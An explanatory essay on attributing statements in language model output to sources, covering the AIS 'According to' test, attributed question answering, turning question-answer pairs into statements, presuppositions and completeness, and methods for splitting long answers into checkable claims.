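# Attributing Statements, Not Only Answers, in the Output of Language Models

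## What does it mean to attribute a statement to a source?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue a piece of writing, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Companies have built chatbots and search engines on such models, and people now ask them questions they would once have taken to a library or a newspaper. According to the University of Oxford's summary of the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report for 2026, weekly use of AI chatbots for news grew from 7% to 10% across the 48 markets surveyed. Some of what the models write is invented, which researchers call hallucination, and readers can seldom detect it from the wording alone because the text is fluent whether or not it is right.

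To attribute a piece of generated text is to give a source that supports it, so that a reader can check the text against that source. Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary for this. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) reviewed 134 papers in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* and found that researchers use the terms citing, attributing and quoting for closely related tasks. A citation is usually the visible pointer, such as a number after a sentence, while attribution is the broader task of linking text to its evidence.

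Commercial systems already attribute pieces of text smaller than a sentence. Anthropic's *Citations*, a guide for software developers, uses a toy document of two sentences, one about green grass and one about a blue sky. When a user asks about both colours, the model replies in a single sentence, but the software links "the grass is green" to one sentence of the document and "the sky is blue" to the other. The opening words "According to the document" have no citation. Google offers developers a similar service, which links each segment of an answer to one or more web pages.

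*Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) argues for giving readers a source rather than only a verdict on whether the text is true. A reader who can see the source can judge its trustworthiness and pick up nuances that a short answer leaves out. Nobody has to determine whether the claim is true, which is hard for all but the simplest questions. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) likewise argues that attribution avoids the need to determine truth directly and lets developers and users judge for themselves.

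### Support, truth and origin

Support is a relation between a statement and a source, so a supported statement can be false if the source is wrong. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for errors in machine-written summaries, gives the example of a passage that contains the words "water has a smell". A summary that describes water as odorless is true but has no support in the passage, while a summary that repeats the mistake is fully supported but false. Researchers have used "hallucination" for both kinds of failure. *HalluLens* (2025), another benchmark, separates them by comparing the text with established knowledge of the world to assess factuality, and with the user's input and the model's training data to assess hallucination.

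Even when many sources support a statement, they may not give a reader good reason to believe it. Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026), in *LaunderBench*, imagine a town called Veramoor. Every page that a search returns says the town was founded in 1204, and a research assistant built on a language model reports the date as widely documented. But the pages all depend, directly or through one another, on a single anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. The pages support the sentence "Veramoor was founded in 1204", and the date may even be correct, but they give the reader no good reason to believe it.

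Support also differs from the causal origin of the text. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen et al., 2023) calls a source corroborative if its content backs the output, and contributive if it influenced the model that produced the output. To find contributive sources, one would ask how the model would have behaved if its developers had left a given document out of the training data. Corroboration requires no such experiment, because the same sources would support the same sentence if a different model wrote it.

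The difference matters even when the model has been given the cited document. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) consider a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin", and cites a document containing that fact. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and giving them to a model along with the question.) The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then attached a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalization. The reader sees the same answer and citation either way. Wallat and colleagues call a citation "faithful" only if its document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

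Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe a case in which a cited source supports an answer but may not have shaped it. A model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of the model's answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode, which had nothing to do with Ledger or the film, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, apparently because of the matching words. The original citation still supported the answer, whatever led the model to choose it. That support is what a reader needs to check a claim, but it isn't enough for an engineer who wants to know how the model arrived at the claim. Some systems write an answer first and search for evidence afterwards, so their citations can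 support the text very well even though they could not have influenced it.

### The "According to" test

The usual definition of support is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google introduced in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). It begins with the easiest kind of text to judge, the standalone proposition, which is a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once a time is specified.

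"George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" is a standalone proposition. "He was 25 years old" is not, because the reader can't tell who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" is not one either, because it doesn't specify which point in the past it refers to. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is a standalone proposition, because the only thing missing is the date of speaking. Harrison died in November 2001, so the sentence is true if spoken in 2021 and false if spoken in 2010. This is why the definition of AIS applies to a pair (s, t) of a proposition and a time.

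Let P be one or more parts of a body of sources, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia. A statement s, read as of time t, is attributable to P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". Rashkin and colleagues also require the system to supply P along with s, so a statement that some page would support does not meet the standard if the system fails to point to that page.

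A Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968. It does not give his age at the release, but a reader can work out that he had turned 25 that February. It is reasonable to say that, according to the paragraph, George Harrison was 25 when the album came out, so the paragraph supports the statement. The test cannot be applied to the sentence "He was 25 years old" on its own, because a hearer would not know who "he" is or what time is meant. In conversation, the earlier turns usually supply this information, and Rashkin and colleagues apply the test to an explicature, a paraphrase that has the same meaning as the original sentence but can be understood alone.

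Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that the generic hearer is an idealization. In one of their examples, a passage lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the hearer must judge whether it supports the statement that the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the statement refers to the versions shown in cinemas. People bring different background knowledge to such a judgement. Rashkin and colleagues told their human judges to assume nothing beyond what the text conveys, and to reject a statement that changes even slight details of the source or leaves out important context.

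A yes-or-no test such as plain AIS also ignores differences in how a source supports a statement, which keeps the test simple. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) illustrates these differences with the sentence "The cat sat on the mat". If a user asks what the cat sat on, the answer can be a direct quotation. A reader can deduce from the event that the cat is able to sit, but concluding that an animal sat on the mat requires the further premise that a cat is an animal. All of these statements count as supported, although a reader might want to check some more carefully than others. Sarkar and colleagues propose that software show readers the type of support, but they concede that almost any inference can seem to need an unstated premise, so the categories could multiply until nobody could apply them consistently.

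Attribution is related to entailment, an idea with a longer history in computing. One text entails another if a person who read the first would conclude that the second is true. This is looser than logical proof, and Worledge and colleagues describe it as approximate reasoning, suited to the fuzziness of ordinary language. A natural language inference (NLI) model predicts whether one text entails another, so its output for a passage and a statement can be used in place of a human judgment on attribution. Bohnet and colleagues use an automatic measure of this kind, AutoAIS, which returns 1 if the passage supports the statement and 0 if it does not.

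The "According to" test handles one statement at a time, but a chatbot's reply may contain dozens. Li and colleagues therefore treat an output as a set of statements s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, each with its own set of citations. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures for scoring such an output, both based on the test. Citation recall is the share of statements needing support that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support the statement they accompany.

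Each measure catches a fault that the other misses. A system that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall, because the right page would always be included, but very low precision. A reply with ten statements and only one citation, which supports its statement, would have 100% precision but 10% recall. Precision is worth measuring because a citation is only the system's claim that support exists. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace the evidence that AI agents use, keeps "cited" and "supported" as separate labels for this reason. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in papers by AI research agents, still introduces attribution with the AIS definition and these two measures.

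### Attributed question answering and the 2022 hypothesis

Bohnet and colleagues, also at Google, began with short answers instead of long replies. In their task, Attributed QA, the input is a question x and the output is a pair (a, c), where a is the answer and c points to one passage in a fixed collection, such as the paragraphs of Wikipedia. One example question is about the order of the Marvel series on Netflix. The answer lists six titles, starting with *Daredevil*, and the pointer leads to a Wikipedia paragraph that names the series with their dates.

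Human raters see the question, the answer and the passage. They decide whether they can interpret all of the information in the answer, and whether the passage fully supports it. If most raters say yes to both, the output counts as attributable. For a system g and n test questions, the score is

E[g] = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ, g(xᵢ), rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the group of raters for question i, and h is 1 if their majority finds the output attributable and 0 otherwise. The score is thus the proportion of questions on which the system gave an answer together with adequate evidence for it.

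The older way to test a question-answering system was to compare its answer with a list of approved ones. Such lists are convenient, but many questions have several defensible answers, and the same answer can be worded in many ways, so a good answer may lose marks because it isn't on the list. A rater without a list would have to search for evidence, but if a passage is attached to the answer, the rater only has to read it. Bohnet and colleagues therefore valued the task of attaching passages to answers for its own sake, and also saw it as a first step towards models that would provide evidence wherever they make statements about the world.

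Bohnet and colleagues write in Remark 5 that attributed QA is perhaps the simplest task of its kind, but that it involves the core problem of attributing statements. Suppose someone asks when the first dinosaurs lived, and the system answers "230 million years ago". Finding a source for this question and answer is closely related to finding one for the statement "the first dinosaurs lived 230 million years ago". In more demanding settings, such as a dialogue or a question with many sides, much of a model's output consists of sequences of such statements. Bohnet and colleagues consider these sequences "essentially equivalent" to answers to questions, and note that many of the statements require attribution.

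They did not pretend that the extension would be automatic, and named three complications. One is the move from question-answer pairs to statements in general. "230 million years ago" is only a fragment, and the question supplies its subject and verb; a sentence in the middle of a long reply has no question of its own to complete it. Another is deciding which statements need attribution. In Attributed QA the user has settled this by asking, since the answer is the thing that needs evidence, but a long reply may mix factual claims with advice, opinions and remarks that merely join one paragraph to the next. The last complication is the complex statement that may have to draw on several sources. The Harrison paragraph happened to contain both the birth date and the album date. Had they stood on separate pages, neither page alone would have supported his age at the release, and a system that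 returned a single pointer c could not have given the full evidence. (The AIS definition allows for this case, since P may have several parts.)

Remark 5 ends with what Bohnet and colleagues call their working hypothesis, that "progress on Attributed QA will extend naturally into more complex tasks." They offer it as a reason to study the small problem first and do not test it in the paper. "Progress" here could mean systems that are better at finding a passage for an answer, or better ways of measuring support, such as an automatic measure that agrees more closely with human raters. One might carry over to long texts without the other.

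## Is a question with its answer the same as a statement?

Bohnet and colleagues called answers and statements "essentially equivalent". One way to test this is to combine a question and its answer into a statement, then check whether a source that supports the pair must also support the statement. Combining them looks trivial in the example about dinosaurs 230 million years ago. It is harder when the question contains a mistake or the answer is a list.

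### From a reply to its explicature

Suppose a user asks for the name of George Harrison's first solo album, and the system replies that it was "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was when it was released, and the system replies "25 years old". A reader can't apply the "According to" test directly to this fragment, but can recover its meaning in two steps. First, the earlier turns show that "he" is Harrison and "it" is the album, so the question is "how old was George Harrison when 'Wonderwall Music' was released?" Second, combining this question with the reply gives the reply's explicature, "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released".

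Rashkin and colleagues define the context c of a sentence x as a pair (cₗ, t), where cₗ contains every sentence that the user and the system produced before x, and t is the time. The context c̄ has the same time but no earlier sentences. The explicatures E(c, x) are the sentences that a reader can interpret in c̄ and that have the same truth-conditional meaning there as x has in c. Truth-conditional meaning is the part of a sentence's meaning that determines in which circumstances it is true. E(c, x) is a set, because the same meaning can be worded in several ways, but Rashkin and colleagues usually write as if it had one member.

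With this in hand they can extend the AIS standard from standalone propositions to sentences in a conversation. A sentence s in context c is attributable to identified sources if and only if it meets four conditions:

1. The system provides the parts P of some body of sources along with s.
2. A reader can interpret s in the context c.
3. The explicature E(c, s) is a standalone proposition.
4. A generic hearer would affirm "According to P, E(c, s)", reading the explicature as of time t.

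The reply "25 years old" meets all four if the system also points to the Wikipedia paragraph with Harrison's date of birth and the date of the album. "He was 25 years old" has the same explicature, so it gets the same result. The equivalence is exact here because the result depends only on the explicature, not on the form of the reply.

Some replies have no explicature. If the system had answered "the band was The Beatles", a reader could not tell which band it meant, because no earlier turn mentions one. Rashkin and colleagues write E(c, s) = NULL for such a reply, and also for "it was 25", because "it" is the wrong pronoun for a person and the number alone is too ambiguous to be read as an age. A generous reader might work out the first reply from the Wikipedia paragraph, which describes Harrison as the lead guitarist of the Beatles, so the human raters decide whether they can interpret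 a reply before they see the source. People tend to help out an unclear speaker, and Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source was crucial to keeping the raters strict.

A reply can also have a clear explicature that is a question rather than a statement. If the system adds "Have you heard that album?", the explicature is "Have you heard the album 'Wonderwall Music'?" No source can support a question, so this sentence fails the requirement of a standalone proposition. Rashkin and colleagues leave such sentences to future work and suggest that an evaluator might check what the question presupposes.

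### Making the translation automatic

Programmers wanted to turn questions and answers into statements well before anyone defined AIS. To check an answer with an NLI model, they had to combine the question and answer into one statement (the hypothesis), which the model could compare with the passage (the premise).

Early programs used grammar rules to turn a question and its answer into a statement. *Improving Retrieval-Based Question Answering with Deep Inference Models* (2018) sorts questions into 36 types, with about four rules for each type. A rule rearranges the question into a statement with a placeholder, which the program replaces with the answer. For example, "Which is the most successful team in the NFL?" and "LA Rams" become "LA Rams is the most successful team in the NFL".

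Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018), in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, built a strong set of rules for turning a question and its answer into a statement, to see how far rules alone could go. Given "Where does Jim go to buy groceries?" and "Trader Joe's", a program must connect "where" with "go" rather than "buy", and choose a preposition to put before "Trader Joe's". English has few clear rules for such choices. For example, one works "at WHO" but "at the UN". Demszky and colleagues therefore paid people online to write statements or correct those the rules had produced, and trained a neural network on the results. The workers never saw the passage containing the answer, so they could not add information from it to the statement. Under the AIS guidelines, raters must likewise ignore the source when they work out what a reply means.

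The network's statement matched a human-written one word for word about half the time. This understates its success, because a question and its answer can have more than one good translation. People rated the grammar of its statements at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 4.6 for human-written statements. Some errors were harmless, as when the rules produced "Madonna was born in August 16, 1958", but others changed the claim. Given a question about when Johnson crashed into the wall and the answer "halfway through the race", the network wrote that Johnson "shot into the wall". A passage about the crash supports the original question and answer but not that statement.

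Demszky and colleagues also tested the underlying assumption that a right answer produces a statement the passage entails and a wrong answer produces one it does not. They asked people to rate 2,000 statements made from questions about film plots. The raters judged more than 90% of the statements from right answers more likely true than false, and about 80% of those from wrong answers unlikely to be true. But about half of the statements in each group fell between clear entailment and clear contradiction, so a yes-or-no verdict leaves out much of the uncertainty.

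A larger pretrained model converted questions and answers into statements much more reliably. Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, trained one on the statements that Demszky and colleagues had collected. It handled awkward questions such as "the first vice president of India who became the president later was?", where the old rules had just replaced "who" with the answer. Their system also took the sentence of the passage that contained the answer, rewrote it so that a reader could understand it alone, and gave it to an NLI model as the premise. When they examined 300 of the system's wrong verdicts by hand, they traced only seven to the conversion. Conversion also worked better than appending the answer to the question. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) still describes it as a way to check answers against a document.

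A statement on its own cannot show that an answer failed to address its question, as one of the seven conversion errors illustrates. The question was "How old is the vice president of the United States?" and the answer was "Mike Pence". The model turned them into "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States". A source could easily support that sentence, though nobody would accept the answer.

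AIS deliberately allows such cases, and Rashkin and colleagues told their raters to ignore whether a reply was relevant. When a user asked in what era the British Invasion in music happened, a system replied that groups such as the Beatles and the Rolling Stones were at its forefront. The raters marked the reply as attributable because the cited document supported it.

AutoAIS, the automatic substitute for these raters, comes in two forms. *RARR* (2022), which describes a method for finding evidence and revising text to fit it, applies AutoAIS to whole sentences. One model first rewrites each sentence to stand alone, using context that includes the user's question. An NLI model then receives a single line in the form "premise: [evidence] hypothesis: [sentence]". In Attributed QA the answer is often a fragment, so Bohnet and colleagues use the NLI model to test whether the passage entails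 the question and answer together. The model returns a probability between 0 and 1, and they count 0.5 or more as support.

Keeping the question intact avoids most of the grammatical problems. "The answer to the question 'when did the first dinosaurs live' is '230 million years ago'" is already a declarative sentence, though clumsy. But the NLI model must then infer the combined meaning of the question and answer, and a person checking a surprising verdict has no written-out statement to examine.

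### What the question takes for granted

In January 2021, Google's search engine answered the question "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" with "Thomas Edison". Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021), in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, use this example to show how an answer can endorse a mistake in the question. The user had assumed that some linguist invented the lightbulb, and any name at all would confirm it. Linguists call such a background assumption a presupposition. Particular words and constructions often introduce one. "Fred's sister" presupposes that Fred has a sister, and "when did Marie Curie discover uranium?" presupposes that she discovered it. (Microsoft's search engine, Bing, answered the latter with "1896".)

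Mistakes of this kind are common in real searches. Kim and colleagues took 100 questions that people had typed into Google and that had no answer on the accompanying Wikipedia page. In 30 of them, both researchers who read the questions found a presupposition they could not verify from the page. One user wanted the stock symbol for Mars candy, but Mars is not publicly traded and so has none. The helpful reply points that out, and the people who compared possible replies for Kim and colleagues preferred ones that did. Such a reply is hard to attribute, though, because writers seldom record that something does not exist.

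Whether the statement keeps the question's presupposition depends on the wording. "The linguist who invented the lightbulb was Thomas Edison" keeps it, while "Thomas Edison invented the lightbulb" drops it. A biography that credits Edison with the invention would support only the shorter sentence. The shorter sentence is a mistranslation by the definition of an explicature, since it can be true when the longer one is not, but a program can easily produce it. Demszky and colleagues found that their programs did worst on questions with "which", most likely because the program has to select which words of a phrase like "which linguist" to include in the statement and where to put them.

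If the converter keeps all the information in the question, an NLI model can detect that the passage doesn't support the resulting statement. Chen and colleagues tested the question "What naval base fell to the Normans?" with the proposed answer "Dyrrachium". The passage said that Dyrrachium, a naval base, "fell again to Byzantine hands", and the NLI model correctly rejected the statement that it fell to the Normans. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, the model rejected the proposed answers to 78.5% of the questions that couldn't be answered from the passage and accepted the right answers to 82.5% of the questions that could.

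The same strictness leads the model to reject some right answers. Ted Danson does play the bad guy in the television series *The Good Place*, but the passage that came with this answer introduces his character, Michael, as the designer of a heaven-like utopia and contains no hint that he is a villain. The model therefore classified "Ted Danson plays the bad guy in The Good Place" as unsupported. Chen and colleagues examined 100 wrong verdicts for each of two collections of questions. In 23 from the first collection and 42 from the second, which consisted of trivia, the passage lacked part of what the question asked about. These verdicts were wrong only according to the answer key. Chen and colleagues argue that it is better to reject such answers, and AIS requires it, because the source must support the whole explicature and not just the name. Human judges may be more lenient. *ExpertQA*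 (2023), a study of answers to questions from specialists, found that an NLI model needs evidence for every part of a claim, while people fill some gaps from their own knowledge.

A system can also avoid adopting the user's mistake by replying in a full sentence. In a conversation from the AIS study, a system had said that John Adams, the future American president, practised law at Harvard, and the user asked what happened after that. The system replied that Adams began reading law under James Putnam in 1756, which the cited page supports. But according to the same page, Adams took a degree from Harvard in 1758 and joined the bar only after finishing his studies with Putnam. Read as an answer, the reply puts his legal training after his legal practice, but on its own it reports the page correctly, and the crowd raters marked it as attributable. (Two of the researchers disagreed with them,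 apparently because the page gives his name only as "adams".) If the system had answered with the fragment "reading law under James Putnam", its explicature would have had to include the false premise, and the page could not have supported it.

Kim and colleagues check presuppositions separately. A program writes out each one as a statement, such as "some linguist invented the lightbulb", and an NLI model compares it with the document. The program worked for 134 of 162 presuppositions. Its failures included turning the phrase "Bachelor's degree" into the statement that someone called Bachelor has a degree. On this approach, a question and its answer correspond to several statements, and a source may support only some of them.

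### Complete answers

If someone asks who came to dinner and hears "Ann and Ben", they will normally conclude that nobody else came. The sentence "Ann and Ben came to dinner" in the middle of a story does not suggest this. Linguists say the answer has an exhaustive reading. They disagree about whether completeness is part of the answer's meaning or the listener infers it by assuming that a helpful speaker would have mentioned everyone. The dispute matters for attribution because an explicature preserves only truth-conditional meaning. If completeness is an inference, the explicature may leave it out, and a source can support the answer without showing that the list is complete.

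The AIS guidelines include a question about who has won the most awards as best player in basketball's All-Star Game. According to the cited document, Bob Pettit and Kobe Bryant are the only players to have won four times. If a system answered only "Bob Pettit", that could plausibly be translated as "Bob Pettit has won the award four times", which the document supports, or as "Bob Pettit alone has won the most awards", which it contradicts. The rater's verdict depends on which statement the rater has in mind.

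Bohnet and colleagues do not require an answer to be complete. One of their questions was where the tea in the Boston Tea Party came from. The answer key listed England and the East India Company, but a system answered "China" and cited a paragraph about the company's right to sell Chinese tea in the American colonies. They count "China" as another valid answer. It can be valid alongside the others only if none of them is read as the complete answer.

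Sometimes the source must be read as exhaustive too. Another system was asked when the Clemson University football team last won the national championship. It answered "2018" and cited a paragraph that mentions victories in 2016 and 2018, while the answer key still had 2016. The paragraph shows that 2018 was the last time only if it lists every win up to the time of the question. AIS accounts for the passage of time, because the explicature keeps the time t, but it leaves the hearer to judge whether the list is complete.

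### What is at issue, and how exactly

A question also shows which part of the resulting statement is in doubt. The same statement, "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released", could answer a question about his age or one about which album came out when he was 25. The user wants evidence for the number in the first case and for the title in the second.

Some of the systems in Attributed QA rely on knowing which words are the answer. They write the answer first, then retrieve 50 passages and choose the highest-ranked one that contains those words. In the dinosaur example, they would look for "230 million years ago". A sentence in a long reply has no words marked as the answer, so a program must match the whole sentence or guess which part a reader would doubt.

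The question can also help show how precise an answer should be. When a user asks when the New York subway opened and the document gives only the year 1904, the AIS guidelines accept "1904" and reject "late 1904", which also answers the question but claims more than the document contains. Round figures are harder to judge. If a page dates the first dinosaurs to 231 million years ago, most people who ask when they lived would accept "230 million years ago" as supported, because the question invites an approximate answer. But in a comparison of two fossils a million years apart, the same page would contradict that figure. A reader who sees only the sentence can't tell which standard to apply.

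### The order of the Netflix shows

Bohnet and colleagues' question about the Marvel series on Netflix raises these difficulties together. The user asks "what is the order of the netflix marvel shows?" and the system answers *Daredevil*, *Jessica Jones*, *Luke Cage*, *Iron Fist*, *The Defenders*, *The Punisher*. The cited paragraph gives the years each series ran. *Daredevil* and *Jessica Jones* began in 2015, *Luke Cage* in 2016, and the other three in 2017.

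A direct translation is "The order of the Netflix Marvel shows is *Daredevil*, *Jessica Jones*, …", but the word "order" comes from the user, who did not explain it. The paragraph supports some readings of the list better than others.

| What the list could mean | Does the paragraph support it? |
|---|---|
| These six are the shows | Yes |
| No show began in an earlier year than the one before it | Yes |
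| Each show came out after the one before it | Only in part |
| This is the best order in which to watch them | No |

Knowing the exact order of release means knowing which show came first in every pair. Six shows make 15 pairs, and the starting years give the order of 11 of them. The years don't give the order of *Daredevil* and *Jessica Jones*, or of the three shows from 2017, which leaves 2 × 6 = 12 possible orders. The paragraph also describes the first four series as "culminating in" *The Defenders*, which places it after *Iron Fist* and reduces the number to six. It mentions that Netflix ordered *The Punisher* in April 2016, but this doesn't establish when the show was released.

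The paragraph also happens to name the shows in the same order as the answer. Many readers would take this order as chronological and agree that, according to the paragraph, the answer is right. A rater who follows the instruction to assume nothing beyond the text should hesitate. The reader and the rater can agree on every fact in the paragraph and still disagree about the answer, because they have translated it into different statements. A converter that wrote "The Netflix Marvel shows are *Daredevil*, *Jessica Jones*, …" would have removed the disagreement by dropping the word "order".

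### Which way the equivalence runs

A clear question with a simple answer is equivalent to a statement. The "According to" test and the entailment check apply to the explicature, so they work the same way wherever it came from, and the time t carries over with it. What "he" refers to, what is presupposed, how complete a list is meant to be and how precise a number is meant to be all depend on context. In Attributed QA the question supplies most of that context, but in a long reply it has to come from the surrounding sentences, which may not provide it.

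Turning a question and its answer into a statement is also much easier than the reverse. A question and its answer usually lead to one statement, or to a few whose differences a careful reader can spell out, but a statement can answer many questions. To treat the sentence about Harrison's age as an answer, a program must first decide whether the question was about his age, the album or the man, and each choice puts a different part of the sentence in doubt. Methods that break a long reply into questions and answers have to make that choice for every sentence.

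## How is a long answer split into statements?

The answer "230 million years ago" to a question about when the first dinosaurs lived contains only one statement to check, but longer answers usually contain several. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked commercial systems for short biographies and compared them with Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about eight sentences and 35 pieces of information, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

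A single verdict on a partly supported text doesn't show how much of it the source supports. AIS requires the source to support everything in a text, so one unsupported detail makes the whole text fail. Min and colleagues compare a biography in which Wikipedia supports two thirds of the information with one in which it supports a tenth. Both score zero on a strict test. Some researchers add a label for partial support, but people may disagree about when it applies. Claim decomposition, which means splitting a text into smaller statements, makes that label unnecessary because each statement is marked as supported or not, and the reader can see which detail failed.

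### Units, from the whole reply to a single detail

A checker could receive the same information about George Harrison in units of several sizes.

| Unit | Example |
|---|---|
| Whole output | A biography of Harrison that includes the sentence below |
| Sentence | "George Harrison released his first solo album, 'Wonderwall Music', in November 1968." |
| Claim | "George Harrison released 'Wonderwall Music' in November 1968." |
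| Triple | (George Harrison, released, "Wonderwall Music") |
| Predicate with one argument | "When did someone release something? In November 1968." |

Sentences are convenient because simple programs can find where they begin and end, but checkers' grades match less often for sentences than for claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) used two language models to grade the same samples of text against Wikipedia. The two models' grades matched for 89% to 92% of claims and 82% to 85% of sentences, probably because a sentence can be partly right.

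A claim is a short sentence in ordinary language, and it may contain as many details as its writer chose to keep together. A triple has a fixed form, with a subject, a relation and an object. Programs can easily compare triples, but a triple that links Harrison to the album has no place for the month the album came out. The month needs another triple, such as ("Wonderwall Music", came out in, November 1968), which leaves out Harrison.

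The smallest unit in the table links a predicate to one of its arguments. A predicate is a word, usually a verb, that expresses an event or a state, and its arguments are the people, things and circumstances involved. "Released" has three arguments in the Harrison sentence (who, what and when), so it produces three units.

### Asking a model for atomic facts

The best-known method of splitting text into claims is the one Min and colleagues devised for FActScore in 2023. They define an atomic fact as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. They gave the biographies to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, along with some worked examples, and asked it to break the text into independent facts. People corrected the lists, and other people then looked up each fact in Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the biography.

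If A is the list of atomic facts in a reply y, and C is the source of knowledge, the score of the reply is

f(y) = (1/|A|) Σ 𝟙[C supports a],

where the sum runs over every fact a in A, and 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A system's FActScore is the average over the replies in which it gave an answer at all. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

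The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, restates these assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they contain mostly specific facts and Wikipedia is fairly consistent about them. An obvious weakness is that the score doesn't penalize omissions, since it measures only what the text contains. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that contains accurate facts but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

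Splitting also creates more to check. A biography contained between 26 and 41 facts on average, depending on the system, and paying people to check one biography cost about $4. Min and colleagues therefore built an automatic version, which uses InstructGPT's lists of facts without human correction.

### Properties and relations

"One piece of information" does not tell a model where to stop. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, looked for a stricter rule in the work of the philosopher Bertrand Russell. In Russell's logical atomism, an atomic fact is either an individual's having a property or a relation between individuals, and all other facts are built from these. Wanner and colleagues combine this with neo-Davidsonian semantics, a theory of meaning named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, which also treats events as individuals. The main part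 of the Harrison sentence then becomes

∃e (Releasing(e) ∧ Agent(e, Harrison) ∧ Theme(e, *Wonderwall Music*) ∧ Time(e, November 1968)).

The formula means that there was an event, it was a release, Harrison did the releasing, the album was what he released, and the release happened in November 1968. Each of these parts could be treated as a claim.

Wanner and colleagues applied the theory by hand instead of writing a program to produce such formulas. They took 21 sentences that FActScore used as worked examples, split them again, and wrote the results as ordinary sentences. For each new sentence, the prompt contained seven fixed examples and one chosen for its similarity to that sentence. The examples mattered more than the instruction, since two methods with different instructions but the same examples produced almost the same number of claims.

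The comparison used biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models. For each method, Wanner and colleagues counted the claims per biography that the original sentence supported, a measure they call DecompScore. Their own method averaged 42.3, FActScore's prompt about 32, and a prompt from WiCE, a collection of Wikipedia claims, 20.0. The same biographies also received different FActScores depending on the method.

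One of the sentences said that Alfred Hitchcock died on April 29, 1980, in Bel-Air, California. None of the methods produced the plain claim that Hitchcock had died, because each attached the date or the place. Suppose a model had written this sentence with the wrong year. The model would score 0 out of 1 if a program kept all the details in one claim, but 4 out of 5 if the program separated the death, the day, the year, the city and the state. The mistake is the same, but the second score makes the model look much more reliable.

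### Selecting and clarifying before splitting

Both of these methods split a sentence without first checking that its meaning is clear. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a system that makes this check before splitting a sentence. Claimify takes a question and a long answer, divides the answer into sentences, and processes each sentence in three stages, using the surrounding text as context.

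The selection stage removes what nobody could verify. From "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", it should remove "iconic" and keep the rest. Sentences with nothing to verify go no further. (Whether a verifiable statement needs a citation is a separate question.)

In the disambiguation stage, a language model looks for words with an unclear reference, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows more than one reading. For example, a sentence stating that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B could mean that both companies made progress in both fields, or that each made progress in one. If the context mentions that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces the water use of farms, most readers would choose the second reading, and Claimify rewrites the sentence to match. If the context only describes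 both companies as "environmental pioneers", readers would have no good reason to choose one reading over the other, so Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts.

The decomposition stage splits what remains into claims that a reader can understand alone. The system puts words it adds from the context in square brackets. For a question about celebrities' views on the Middle East, the sentence "John has called for peace" might become "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets show a checker which parts of the claim the system inferred, which Metropolitansky and Larson consider less reliable than the rest.

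Discarding an ambiguous sentence keeps a fact-checker from testing a claim that the text never made. It helps readers of the answer less, because they still see the sentence but get no evidence for any of it.

### Back to questions and answers

In *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2026) argue that supposedly atomic claims still combine several pieces of information. Their method, QASemConsistency, uses pairs of one predicate and one argument, and writes each pair as a short question with its answer. The programs in the previous section did the reverse, turning questions and answers into statements. QASemConsistency produces a question for every argument, so it does not have to predict which question a sentence was meant to answer.

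A trained model writes the questions and answers for each verb in the text and each noun that describes an event, such as "death". The model scored 75.9 out of 100 for verbs and 72.4 for nouns when its pairs were compared with pairs written by people, on a measure that penalizes both wrong and missing pairs. A person or another model then decides whether the source supports each pair.

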